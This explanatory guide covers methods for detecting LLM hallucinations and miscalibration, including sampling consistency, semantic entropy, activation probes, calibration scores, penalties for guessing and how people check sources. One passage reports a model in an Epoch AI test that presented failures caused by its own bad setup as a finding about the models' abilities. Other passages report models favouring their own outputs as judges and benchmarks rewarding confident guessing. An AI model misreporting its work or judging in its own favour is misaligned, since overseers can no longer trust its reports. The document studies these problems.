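A model chooses each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. These answers tend to agree if the fact appears often in the training text, and to differ if the model is guessing.

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) turned this into a check that works on any chatbot. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. Only 27% were accurate. For each passage, their program generated 20 more from the same prompt, then asked a model whether each new passage supported each sentence of the original. A sentence's score is the share of new passages that don't support it.

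Ranking the sentences by this score put most of the false ones at the top. Precision, averaged over every cut-off, was 93%, compared with 88% for the best score based on GPT-3's word probabilities. Random order would have scored 73%, because 73% of the sentences contained errors. Finding wholly wrong sentences in passages that were not complete inventions was harder, and the check scored 53%, compared with 39% for word probabilities and 30% for random order.

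Four extra passages worked almost as well as 20. A version that needs much less computation, which only looks for words that are rare in the other passages, reached 86% on the first task. *SelfCheck-Eval* refines the word count by treating words with very similar meanings as one. But on the hard task, a single paragraph of real evidence worked better than any of these methods. When Manakul and colleagues compared the sentences with the opening of the person's Wikipedia article instead of the 20 passages, precision rose from 53% to 65%.

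### Semantic entropy

Counting different answers is misleading if they differ only in wording, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the answers by meaning before measuring how far they spread. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, which a language model judges. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, then

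semantic entropy = −(sum of *p* ln *p* over all the groups).

Suppose an editor asks a chatbot ten times, in separate chats, how much floods like those in the sample paragraph raise the risk of cholera. Seven answers amount to "they double it", two to "they raise it by half", and one to "not at all". The entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning give −1 ln 1 = 0, and ten different ones give ln 10, or 2.30.

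This version needs only the text of the answers. The full version weights each answer by the probability the model assigned it, but Farquhar and colleagues found that the simple count worked about as well.

"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" tested the full semantic entropy measure on six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with five sets of questions on trivia, general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. It scored each method by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks less certain than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect method gets 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, while entropy computed on the exact wording averaged 0.69. Grouping answers by meaning therefore helps, but semantic entropy would still put about one such pair in five in the wrong order.

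Some mistakes came from how the program grouped answers. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date implies the year but not the other way around, so the program put the two answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

The more serious weakness is that the calculation doesn't compare the answers with any facts. If all ten answers are "they double it", the entropy is 0 whether or not floods double the risk. Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure for "confabulations", wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked about the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one. The measure can't detect a misconception that the model learned from its training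 text, because the model repeats it every time and the entropy is as low as for a correct answer.

### Questions about a long answer

Two generated biographies of the same person may differ only because one covers family and the other covers career, so comparing whole passages confuses uncertainty about the facts with choice of topic. To avoid this, Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 fairly obscure people into 150 claims. A model wrote questions that each claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. They then computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This method detected errors better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

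Long answers can also be consistent because they build on the same early mistake. A model writes each word to fit the words before it, so if it gets someone's profession wrong in the first sentence, it may invent a career to match. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) describes a case where several sampled biographies contained the same mistake about a person's profession and so closely resembled one another. Asked only about the profession in a new session, the model gave conflicting answers.

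A method called interrogative uncertainty quantification uses this difference. The model writes five long answers and splits them into claims. It writes up to three questions about each claim and answers them without seeing the original text. It then estimates how much the new answers contradict the long answer up to that point. The final score combines these contradictions with the level of agreement among the five long answers. A contradicted claim also lowers confidence in the claims that follow it, with less effect on those further away.

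On biographies, the average AUROC over six models was 0.86, compared with 0.83 for agreement among the long answers alone. On questions about a wider range of topics, it was 0.74 compared with 0.72. These gains are small and require a lot of computation. Checking 485 long answers from GPT-4o took more than 61,000 short answers, or about 126 for each long one. The same model also performs nearly every step, and Fan, Duan and Xu warn that it may hallucinate during the process without anyone noticing.

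GPT-4o contradicted its own biographies least often, but its errors in them were the hardest to detect, with an AUROC of only 0.75 compared with 0.85 to 0.93 for the other five models. This could mean that better models make fewer random errors and that their remaining errors are more consistent. The pattern didn't hold on the other set of questions, though, and results for GPT-3 or Llama 2 may not apply to the models of late 2026.

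### Word probabilities

Repeated sampling estimates the probabilities that a model assigns to every candidate before it picks a word or a piece of one. Manakul and colleagues explain that after "Lionel Messi is a", "footballer" gets a high probability and "carpenter" a low one. After "John Smith is a", the probabilities are spread over many professions, and whichever the model picks is likely to be wrong for the John Smith in question.

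A checker can therefore flag sentences that contain an improbable word. This takes almost no extra computation if the developer makes the probabilities available, but many developers don't do so for their commercial models. Using another model's probabilities instead works badly. When Manakul and colleagues used average word probabilities from LLaMA to check GPT-3's passages, precision was 75%, barely better than putting the sentences in random order, probably because the two models tend to phrase things differently.

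Phrasing also makes word probabilities less reliable in long text. A word can be improbable because the model is unsure of the fact or because the sentence could continue in many good ways. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested a score based on word probabilities with a small Llama model. It reached 0.94 on short trivia answers, which leave little room for variation, but only 0.74 on long factual answers. Fan, Duan and Xu got between 0.62 and 0.65 on biographies with three measures of this kind, and about 0.71 when they computed the probabilities on short answers to separate questions instead.

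### Classifiers that read a model's activations

Before a model assigns probabilities, it represents the text so far as long lists of numbers called activations. A classifier, often called a probe, can learn to use those numbers to detect whether a name is familiar or made up. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Because the model computes the activations anyway, the probe can score each word as it appears.

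Obeso and colleagues needed training text in which every invented detail was labelled. They had models write long answers full of names, dates, court cases and citations, then used Claude Sonnet 4 with web search to check and label each one. A person who reviewed 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them. When the team inserted 904 errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labeller found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

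The probes still did much better than the alternatives on long answers. These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B, on general topics and on medical questions that were not in the training data:

| Method | AUROC, general | AUROC, medical | Invented details caught, general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities (entropy) | 0.71 | 0.65 | 30% |
| Semantic entropy, adapted to long text | 0.71 | 0.60 | 39% |
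| Simple probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe plus small changes to the model | 0.90 | 0.91 | 72% |

The last column shows each method's recall when it wrongly flags 10% of genuine details. At 70% recall, a report with 200 names and dates, 10 of them invented, would get 26 flags. Seven of those would be correct, and three inventions would be missed. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for practical use. They also tried having the model stop and answer "I don't know" whenever the score got too high. The remaining answers were more accurate, but cutting hallucinations by a worthwhile amount also removed about half of the correct answers.

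The earlier work on semantic entropy reached the opposite conclusion about trained classifiers. In that work, a classifier that read the model's final activations averaged 0.69, below semantic entropy, and did worse when the questions came from a different collection than its training examples. The results may differ partly because Farquhar and colleagues drew only 400 training questions from each collection, while Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000 labelled answers. The two studies also tested different kinds of text. On short trivia answers from the small Llama model, the simple probe and semantic entropy scored almost the same, at 0.92 and 0.91.

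Probes trained on enough suitable data work fairly well on other kinds of answers. Those trained on names and dates also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, with an AUROC of about 0.87 for the larger Llama. Probes trained on long answers worked on short ones, but training only on short answers, which are easier to produce, lowered AUROC on long text by about 0.10.

A probe can also check text from another model if the probe's own model reads that text first. Across five models, checking another model's text usually lowered the AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04. In principle, an organization could run an open model over text from a commercial chatbot. However, every probe did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because those models state true facts that the smaller model never learned. All five were open models from 2024 and early 2025, much weaker than the chatbots whose text people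 check today.

*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network, which can detect more complicated patterns, and reports better detection than simple probes. Even with a better classifier, the main gap in the approach is that many false sentences contain no invented detail. For example, "Marie Curie was born in Paris" combines a real person and a real city. Obeso and colleagues say their method may miss such wrong relations, as well as faulty reasoning and contradictions of a supplied document.

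### Asking a model to review the text

Anyone can paste a draft into a chatbot and ask for a critique. Another method is to have two models argue for opposite answers while a third model or a person decides between them. Without a source, both methods work best on errors that are visible in the text, such as a total that doesn't match its parts or two dates that can't both be right. They can't settle how many people a flood displaced, and a debate about that number would only show which side argued better.

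For facts, it is better to turn each claim into a question and have the model answer it in a new chat. If the draft is still in the chat, the model may repeat it. The same precaution exposed the false profession in the biographies.

A reviewer checks text better when it has information that the writer lacked. Farquhar and colleagues showed a model its answer next to several alternatives it had generated, along with some worked examples, and asked whether the answer was true. The average AUROC was 0.70, well below that of semantic entropy, although larger models did better. In Manakul and colleagues' test with four extra passages, ChatGPT's judgments of GPT-3's sentences had a correlation of 0.76 with human scores, compared with 0.73 for GPT-3's own judgments. Giving ChatGPT the opening of the Wikipedia article raised the correlation to 0.86, a larger gain than switching the reviewer from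 GPT-3 to ChatGPT.

A model reviewing its own work can miss a mistake because it repeats the assumption that caused it. In a test by the research group Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes this as a flaw in the setup. A reviewer who opened a few of the failed runs could have spotted the cause, but asking for a better-written report would not have fixed it. Later models still need such a reviewer. In November, Hong tested six models on Epoch AI's own work tasks for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

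Models may also favour their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce this preference and sometimes made it worse. An editor who asks a chatbot to choose between its draft and a colleague's correction should therefore give its choice little weight. Telling the model to be neutral doesn't remove the preference either. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) measured how much a model's favouritism changed with the identity researchers gave it. GPT-4o's changed by 6.3 standard deviations in the main study and still by more than 3.6 in follow-up studies that told it to be unbiased. By convention, a difference of 0.8 is large. Leaving out who or what wrote a draft seems sensible, though a model might still recognize its own style.

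Some of this apparent favouritism is probably poor judgement. A model that gets a question wrong will tend to approve the same wrong answer, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates the two causes by comparing how a judge treats its own answers with how it treats answers from models of similar ability. On a set of mathematics problems, this comparison removed almost 99% of the measured self-preference. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, 7 of the 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

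That is only partly reassuring for an editor. If a judge accepts a similar model's wrong answers about as readily as its own, switching to that model helps very little. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of errors. If their misses were independent, 4% of errors would get past both. But if the second reviewer also misses 60% of the errors that got past the first, 12% get past both. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same web text, so a mistake that many pages repeat can get past all of them. Their agreement, like that of web pages that copy one another, is weaker evidence than it looks. A second chatbot is more useful if it has search results or documents to check against.

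### The four sentences again

Suppose a chatbot wrote the sample paragraph with the government bulletin in its prompt, and an editor can ask it the same questions again.

Sentence 3 is the easiest to catch. The model will probably invent different answers if it is asked ten times for the title and journal of Marten and Osei's 2024 study. A probe trained on citations might flag the two names as the model writes them. Neither result would prove that the citation is fabricated, because a real but obscure study could produce the same results. The model might still say that floods double the risk of cholera every time it is asked, if that belief is common in its training text.

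For sentence 1, the editor can ask the model ten times how many people the bulletin counts as displaced. If the model confused the two figures only once, most of the answers will be 18,000 and will differ from the sentence. If it misreads the bulletin every time, all ten answers will be 48,000, the entropy will be 0, and the check will miss the error. A probe would probably miss it too, since 48,000 is a real figure from the bulletin.

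Sentence 2 contains no invented name or number that a probe could find. Repeating a question could help if some answers come back as "suspected". "Suspected" doesn't imply "confirmed", so the program that groups the answers should keep the two separate, because merging them would hide the overstatement.

Sentence 4 is true, but this check might well flag it. If little has been written about the district capital, the model may put it on the east bank in six answers and on the west bank in four. The entropy is then 0.67, close to the maximum for two groups, and the editor still has to check a map to find out which bank is correct.

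## Checking whether stated certainty is warranted

A chatbot may label its answers "90% sure" when only 70% of them are right. To detect this, a checker needs many of the chatbot's answers and a key with the correct ones. A report may also contain "confirmed" where its source has "suspected", which is a fault even if the model that wrote it is usually right. A checker can find this fault using only the sentence and its source.

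### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Suppose a model answers 200 questions and gives a confidence with each answer. It gives 90% for 100 answers, of which 70 are right, and 60% for the other 100, of which 55 are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps. Larger groups count for more. If *n* of the *N* answers are in a group, then

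ECE = sum over the groups of (*n*/*N*) × |accuracy − confidence|

= 0.5 × |0.70 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.55 − 0.60| = 0.125.

On average, the model's confidence is 12.5 percentage points away from its accuracy. ECE measures only the size of this gap, not whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. When a model gives many different percentages, researchers group them into ranges such as 80% to 90%, and opposite errors within a range can cancel out.

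A low ECE doesn't guarantee that stated confidence is useful. The model got 125 of the 200 answers right, or 62.5%. If it had stated 62.5% confidence in every answer, its ECE would be 0, but those scores wouldn't help an editor decide which answers to check first.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.36 at 60%. For the 200 answers,

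Brier score = (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81 + 55 × 0.16 + 45 × 0.36) / 200 = 0.25.

A lower Brier score is better, and 0.25 is bad because writing "50%" beside every answer would get the same score. With the correct confidences of 70% and 55%, the score would fall to 0.229, slightly better than the 0.234 for giving 62.5% every time. The Brier score therefore rewards separating good answers from bad ones, which ECE doesn't.

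### Confidence in numbers and in words

A model can state its confidence as a percentage or in words such as "probably". Researchers can also estimate its confidence from the probabilities it computes or from how often its repeated answers agree. Terranova, Birch and Ross compared these four measures in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (November 2026), testing 23 versions of open models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages.

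The probability that a model assigned to its chosen option was the best calibrated measure, followed by agreement among ten repeated answers, certainty expressed in words, and stated percentages. When giving percentages, the models favoured multiples of five and sometimes stated confidence below 25% on questions with four options, where a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. Asking for a hedged answer made the models' internal probabilities less reliable. Their average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.11 with a plain prompt to 0.28 with a prompt that asked for hedges and gave examples.

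The ranking changed when Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options and let a smaller group of models reply freely. Confidence expressed in words then had an ECE of 0.49, compared with 0.54 for average word probabilities, which also depend on phrasing. Both errors are about half the scale, so neither measure is much use to someone checking a report.

The models were best calibrated in English, significantly better than in every other language except French, and calibration still differed between languages after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Larger models were better calibrated, but the largest had only 32 billion parameters, so leading commercial chatbots may be better calibrated than these figures suggest.

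An editor can run a similar test on the office's chatbot, using questions from the office's own field. The test requires a fair number of questions. If 70 out of 100 answers marked "90%" are right, the long-run accuracy for such answers could still be anywhere from about 60% to 80%.

Chatbots also put other people's numbers into words, for instance to explain a flood forecast. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested nine models on this task. Each prompt contained 100 estimates of the probability of an event, such as a catastrophic flood next year. The model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was. Two forecasts can both centre on 70% but differ in certainty because the estimates are more widely spread in one than in the other.

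The score ran from 0 to 1 and measured whether stronger phrases went with higher numbers, with a deduction for phrases the model never used. This is a different sense of "calibration", since the test had no real floods to compare the forecasts with. GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the test, scored 0.96 on likelihood. On average, its phrases were within 8 percentage points of the values that experts attach to them, while the other models were off by 24 to 41 points. On the certainty of the forecast, GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37, and no model scored above 0.40. The models kept choosing phrases such as "somewhat certain" whatever the spread of the estimates. Giving them the centre and a measure of the spread directly didn't help, so the difficulty seems to be in choosing the words.

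The test accounts for some of those low scores. Even its least certain forecasts had a standard deviation of only about seven percentage points, so a careful person might call all of the forecasts fairly certain. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the same choices against the variance of the forecasts, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. That is still too low to trust a summary's description of certainty without checking the forecast's range.

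### What readers take a hedge to mean

Researchers have to turn a hedge into a number before they can compare it with a model's accuracy. The simplest way is a fixed list in which "likely" always means 70%, but readers don't agree on such values. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to differences in how people interpret the same phrase and partly to the sentences themselves. One sentence may contain several cues, as in "I believe it is probably", and the context changes the meaning of each.

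They therefore give each hedge a range of values, described by a beta distribution, which is a curve between 0 and 1 with parameters α and β. Its mean, α/(α + β), is the probability that readers perceive on average, and a larger sum α + β indicates closer agreement among them. If α is 8 and β is 2, the mean is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 12 percentage points. Raising α to 80 and β to 20 leaves the mean unchanged but reduces the standard deviation to 4 points.

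Terranova and colleagues fitted such curves to the judgements of up to ten native speakers per language. Each person read answers with various hedges and marked the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to attach to the answer. English speakers' ranges averaged 23 points wide, so even a single reader doesn't take a hedge as an exact number. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values than most others to the most doubtful phrases, and Japanese speakers gave lower values to the most confident ones.

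The differences between languages are hard to interpret because each language had its own phrases, which a model had written. Readers within a language probably also disagree more than the curves show. The researchers excluded anyone who put the bottom of the range for a high-certainty phrase below 40%, or the top of the range for a low-certainty phrase above 60%. This rule removed careless participants, but also people who sincerely read the phrases in an unusual way.

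Once hedges have numbers, a program can correct them. The one that Yeh and colleagues built estimates how confident an answer sounds, adjusts that figure to match past accuracy, and has a model rewrite the answer with a hedge close to the new figure. The adjustment is

logit(new) = *w* × logit(old) + *b*,

where logit(*x*) is ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), and the program fits *w* and *b* to answers that somebody has already marked right or wrong. For the 200 answers above, *w* = 0.36 and *b* = 0.05 turn 90% into 70% and 60% into 55%. The rewritten answer might then have "probably" instead of "almost certainly".

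This improved calibration by up to 58% on the kinds of questions used to fit it. However, the program's list of hedges is based on how language models interpret them, and people may interpret them differently. The corrected hedge also reflects only how often similar answers were right, not the evidence for the specific claim.

A person writing a report can avoid much of this trouble by putting the number next to the word, as in "likely (about 70%)".

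### Why guessing pays

Models sound too sure partly because of how developers test them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so on such a test guessing scores slightly higher on average than admitting ignorance.

Kalai and colleagues compare two models that are identical except that the first answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain and the second always guesses. Suppose both can answer 60 of 100 questions, and a quarter of the guesses on the other 40 are right. The first model scores 60 and the second scores 70, even though the second gives 30 false answers. Developers want high scores on the well-known tests, so their models come to behave like the second. Kalai and colleagues think a few extra tests for hallucination won't change this while the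 main tests still penalize "I don't know".

Their remedy is to change the scoring of the main tests, by taking off points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *c*, and "I don't know" gets 0. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, then

expected score from answering = *p* − (1 − *p*)*c*.

Answering is better than abstaining when the expected score for answering is above 0, which means *p*/(1 − *p*) > *c*. If the penalty is *c* = *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is the confidence the tester wants, the condition becomes *p*/(1 − *p*) > *t*/(1 − *t*), which is equivalent to *p* > *t*.

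| Confidence required (*t*) | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0% (the usual scoring) | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

With a penalty of 1, the honest model still scores 60, and the guesser drops to 60 + 10 − 30 = 40.

The test should state the threshold in its instructions, so that every model has the same rule for when to abstain. An editor can put that rule in a prompt, such as "Answer only if you are at least 90% sure, because a wrong answer loses nine points." The rule is only as reliable as the model's calibration. The model in the first example, whose "90%" answers are wrong 30% of the time, would still give those answers and lose an average of 0.3 × 9 − 0.7 = 2 points on each.

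The argument explains why developers have an incentive to train models that guess, but not how much of the guessing results from that incentive. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can always abstain. Recent results support this, since some leading models now guess far less than others.

### Guessing rates in fall 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual recall in six areas, including law, health and software engineering. The firm reports a net score, which adds a point for each right answer and takes one off for each wrong answer. This is the rule above with a threshold of 50%. It also reports a "hallucination rate":

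hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer in half of the cases where it failed to give the right one, not that half of its answers were wrong.

In late October, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). OpenAI's next models guessed more, with rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from November 17. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports a September rate of 54% for GPT-6.1 Sol, down from 60% for GPT-6 Sol. The September figures come from an older set of questions, so they aren't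 directly comparable with the November ones.

A low hallucination rate can mean fewer useful answers. Argon got 48% of the questions right and Carbon got 58%. Carbon guessed wrong more often, but its net score was higher because its extra correct answers more than made up for that. A model that never answers has a hallucination rate of 0 but gives no useful answers. An earlier version of Artificial Analysis's results page listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

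The best model therefore depends on how heavily the user penalizes wrong answers. The last column of this table applies a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer, which suits a user who wants answers only when the model is more than 90% confident. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score (penalty 1) | Score with penalty 9 |
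|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | 67 | about −30 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 4.5% | 11% | 54 | about 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | 48 | about −90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 4% | 46 | about 30 |

Fable 5.2 leads by a wide margin when a wrong answer loses one point, because there are few questions it can't answer, but Argon leads when a wrong answer loses nine. The comparison is a little unfair because the models' instructions didn't mention the higher penalty, and some models might have abstained more if they had.

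Half of Argon's responses were partial answers or refusals, and a person or a search tool has to deal with those questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) suggest in *AA-Omniscience* that models with less knowledge but few hallucinations may suit systems that can look things up, because an "I don't know" can start a search. When they published the test in November 2025, only three leading models had a net score above 0. GPT-5, which tied for the highest accuracy at 39%, had a hallucination rate of 81%.

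Scoring has also begun to change as Kalai and colleagues wanted. In the overall ranking that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October, accuracy on this test counts for 10% of a model's score and avoiding hallucinations for 5%. Developers who care about their ranking now have some reason to let a model abstain.

### Comparing the wording with the source

These figures can't show whether a particular sentence goes beyond its evidence. To determine that, the checker compares each claim's hedges, causal verbs, scope, numbers and dates with those in the passage it relies on. The examples in this table are invented.

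| Compare | Source | Text | What the text has added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges | The pump may have failed. | The pump failed. | Certainty |
| Causal verbs | Villages that drank from open wells had more cases. | Open wells caused more cases. | A cause |
| Scope | Most of the 40 families interviewed in one camp had lost livestock. | Most displaced families lost livestock. | Every other camp |
| Numbers | Between 900 and 1,500 homes collapsed. | The flood destroyed 1,200 homes. | Precision |
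| Dates | On 3 May, the road was impassable. | The road is impassable. | The present |

It matters what a hedge expresses doubt about, as well as how much doubt it expresses. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues recall the alarm in 2015, when the World Health Organization's cancer agency put processed meat in its top category of carcinogens. The category reflects how sure the agency is that something can cause cancer, not how much it raises the risk, but many people took it to mean a large increase. A text that treats certainty that something can cause cancer as certainty that it greatly raises the risk overstates the evidence, even if it keeps every hedge.

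Causal verbs such as "causes", "prevents", "reduces" and "drives" are usually too strong if the source uses "linked to" or "associated with". In a study that links open wells to illness, for example, the villages with open wells may also have been poorer or further from a clinic, which could explain the illness. A randomized trial can justify a causal verb, so the checker may need to look at how the researchers got their result.

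For scope, the checker asks which people, places and conditions the source covers, and whether the text goes beyond them. Summaries often leave out that a result came from mice or from one hospital. The details most often lost from numbers are the range, words such as "about" and "up to", and the starting point. "Doubles the risk" can mean a rise from 1 in 10 to 2 in 10 or from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. When comparing dates, the checker again uses the date of the observation.

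A text can also understate its evidence. If a bulletin reports a count of 18,000 displaced people, "some people may have been displaced" is wrong too. A model that adds "may" to every sentence has the same fault as one that gives 62.5% confidence for every answer, because readers can't tell the strong claims from the weak ones.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured how often summaries widen the scope of a finding by comparing 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original scientific texts. Even when prompted for accuracy, most of the models generalized more broadly than the originals. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. A typical change is from past to present tense, which turns "the treatment was effective in this trial" into "the treatment is effective", so a result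 about the trial's patients reads as a claim about everyone. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, but all ten are now well out of date, and current models may behave differently.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with summaries written by people. The odds that a summary contained a broad generalization were 4.85 times as high for the models (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Their abstract describes this as nearly five times more likely, which is also too strong, because odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30% of the human summaries had contained a broad generalization, the odds would be 0.43. Odds 4.85 times as high would correspond to 68% of summaries, a little more than twice the human share.

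### "Suspected" and "confirmed"

Sentence 2 of the sample paragraph is "Cholera has been confirmed in two camps," but the bulletin of 3 May lists cholera only as suspected. The sentence drops the hedge and also adds a claim of confirmation that the bulletin doesn't make.

In cholera reports, "suspected" usually means that patients' symptoms fit a standard description, and "confirmed" means that a laboratory has found the bacterium. "Suspected" therefore doesn't stand for any particular probability. If a bulletin reports suspected cholera, rewriting that as "Cholera is probably present" would give readers an estimate that the bulletin doesn't contain. "Cholera may have been confirmed" would be worse, because it suggests that a laboratory result exists and the writer hasn't seen it.

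The bulletin's three facts also don't place the suspected cholera in camps, let alone in two of them. If an editor corrected only the verb, to "Cholera is suspected in two camps", the sentence would still be unsupported. The editor would also have to cut "in two camps" unless another source supported it.

The sentence also needs a date. It contains no causal verb, so there is nothing to correct there.

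Asking the chatbot how sure it is won't help. Even if it answers "95%", and 95% of such answers are right, the word in the bulletin is still "suspected". On this evidence, the editor can write "The government suspected cholera in the northern district as of 3 May." The editor could also call the district health office to find out whether a laboratory has since confirmed it. If so, the editor can write "confirmed" and cite the laboratory's result and its date.

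## What human reviewers catch and where their time goes

Human reviewers, like other checks, accept some false claims and reject some true ones. Their recall and false-alarm rate change with what they see alongside the claim.

### Explanations and sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions with help from an invented chatbot that was wrong half the time. Some of its answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links to real web pages, some with both and some with neither. Each question had two possible answers, so a participant who disagreed with the chatbot was in effect flagging its answer as wrong.

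| What the participant saw | Wrong answers rejected (recall) | Right answers rejected (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and sources | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Participants rejected wrong answers more often than right ones only when sources were provided. They missed many wrong answers partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil.

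The chatbot wrongly answered "yes" to that question, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which means only about half of the continent's people live in Brazil. Contradictions like this made people more suspicious, but they still agreed with about 70% of such answers, compared with 83% of wrong answers whose explanations were consistent.

Participants opened a source in about 26% of the tasks that offered any, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a source got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Part of that difference may come from differences between people who choose to open sources and people who don't. Those who opened a source also spent about twice as long on the question, 2.1 minutes compared with 1.1.

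People may judge accuracy better when they search for evidence themselves than when they are given it. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, asked 560 people to rate the accuracy of nine chatbot answers. One group saw three Google results beside each answer, another ran its own searches, and a control group had neither. Both groups with search results rated false answers lower than the control group did. Only the group that ran its own searches also rated true answers higher than the control group did.

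### How often people open links

People seem to click less in ordinary use. Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they very rarely clicked on the sources in Google's AI summaries. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) puts the figure at 1% of visits to pages with a summary. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study of several chatbots in which ChatGPT had the highest click rate, at about 12%. Most satisfaction scores were still high, even for systems with less accurate references.

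Self-reported click rates are higher. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users in a British survey said they click through to links. People may also click more when they are being watched. Kim and colleagues recorded source clicks in 64% of cases in a preliminary study where participants talked through their work. An organization that relies on staff to check links should therefore look at which links they open, not just ask them.

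### Highlights, confidence labels and hedges

Highlighting doubtful sentences shows a reviewer where to look. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people AI answers about invented company documents. Many of the answers contained one or two planted errors. The participants had five minutes per answer to complete a short quiz and could open the documents. They answered 78% of the quiz questions correctly with no highlights, 84% with one colour, and 88% when different colours marked contradicted and unsupported sentences.

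Adding a short explanation of each highlight brought no measurable gain (87%), although participants tended to rank that version as the most useful. With the explanations, they opened the documents about 9 times per 20 answers instead of 12. That difference could be due to chance, but some participants said the explanations let them answer immediately.

The highlights in this test came from a detector that labelled 97% of sentences correctly, better than most checkers do on real text. When Kamei and colleagues switched the labels on half of another set of answers, participants got 79% of the questions right with the switched labels and 90% with the original ones. The two halves used different questions, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but bad highlights could plausibly cancel the benefit of good ones.

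Highlights can also mark the facts that support an answer. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students each checked ten answers to arithmetic and reading questions, and these highlights made them faster.

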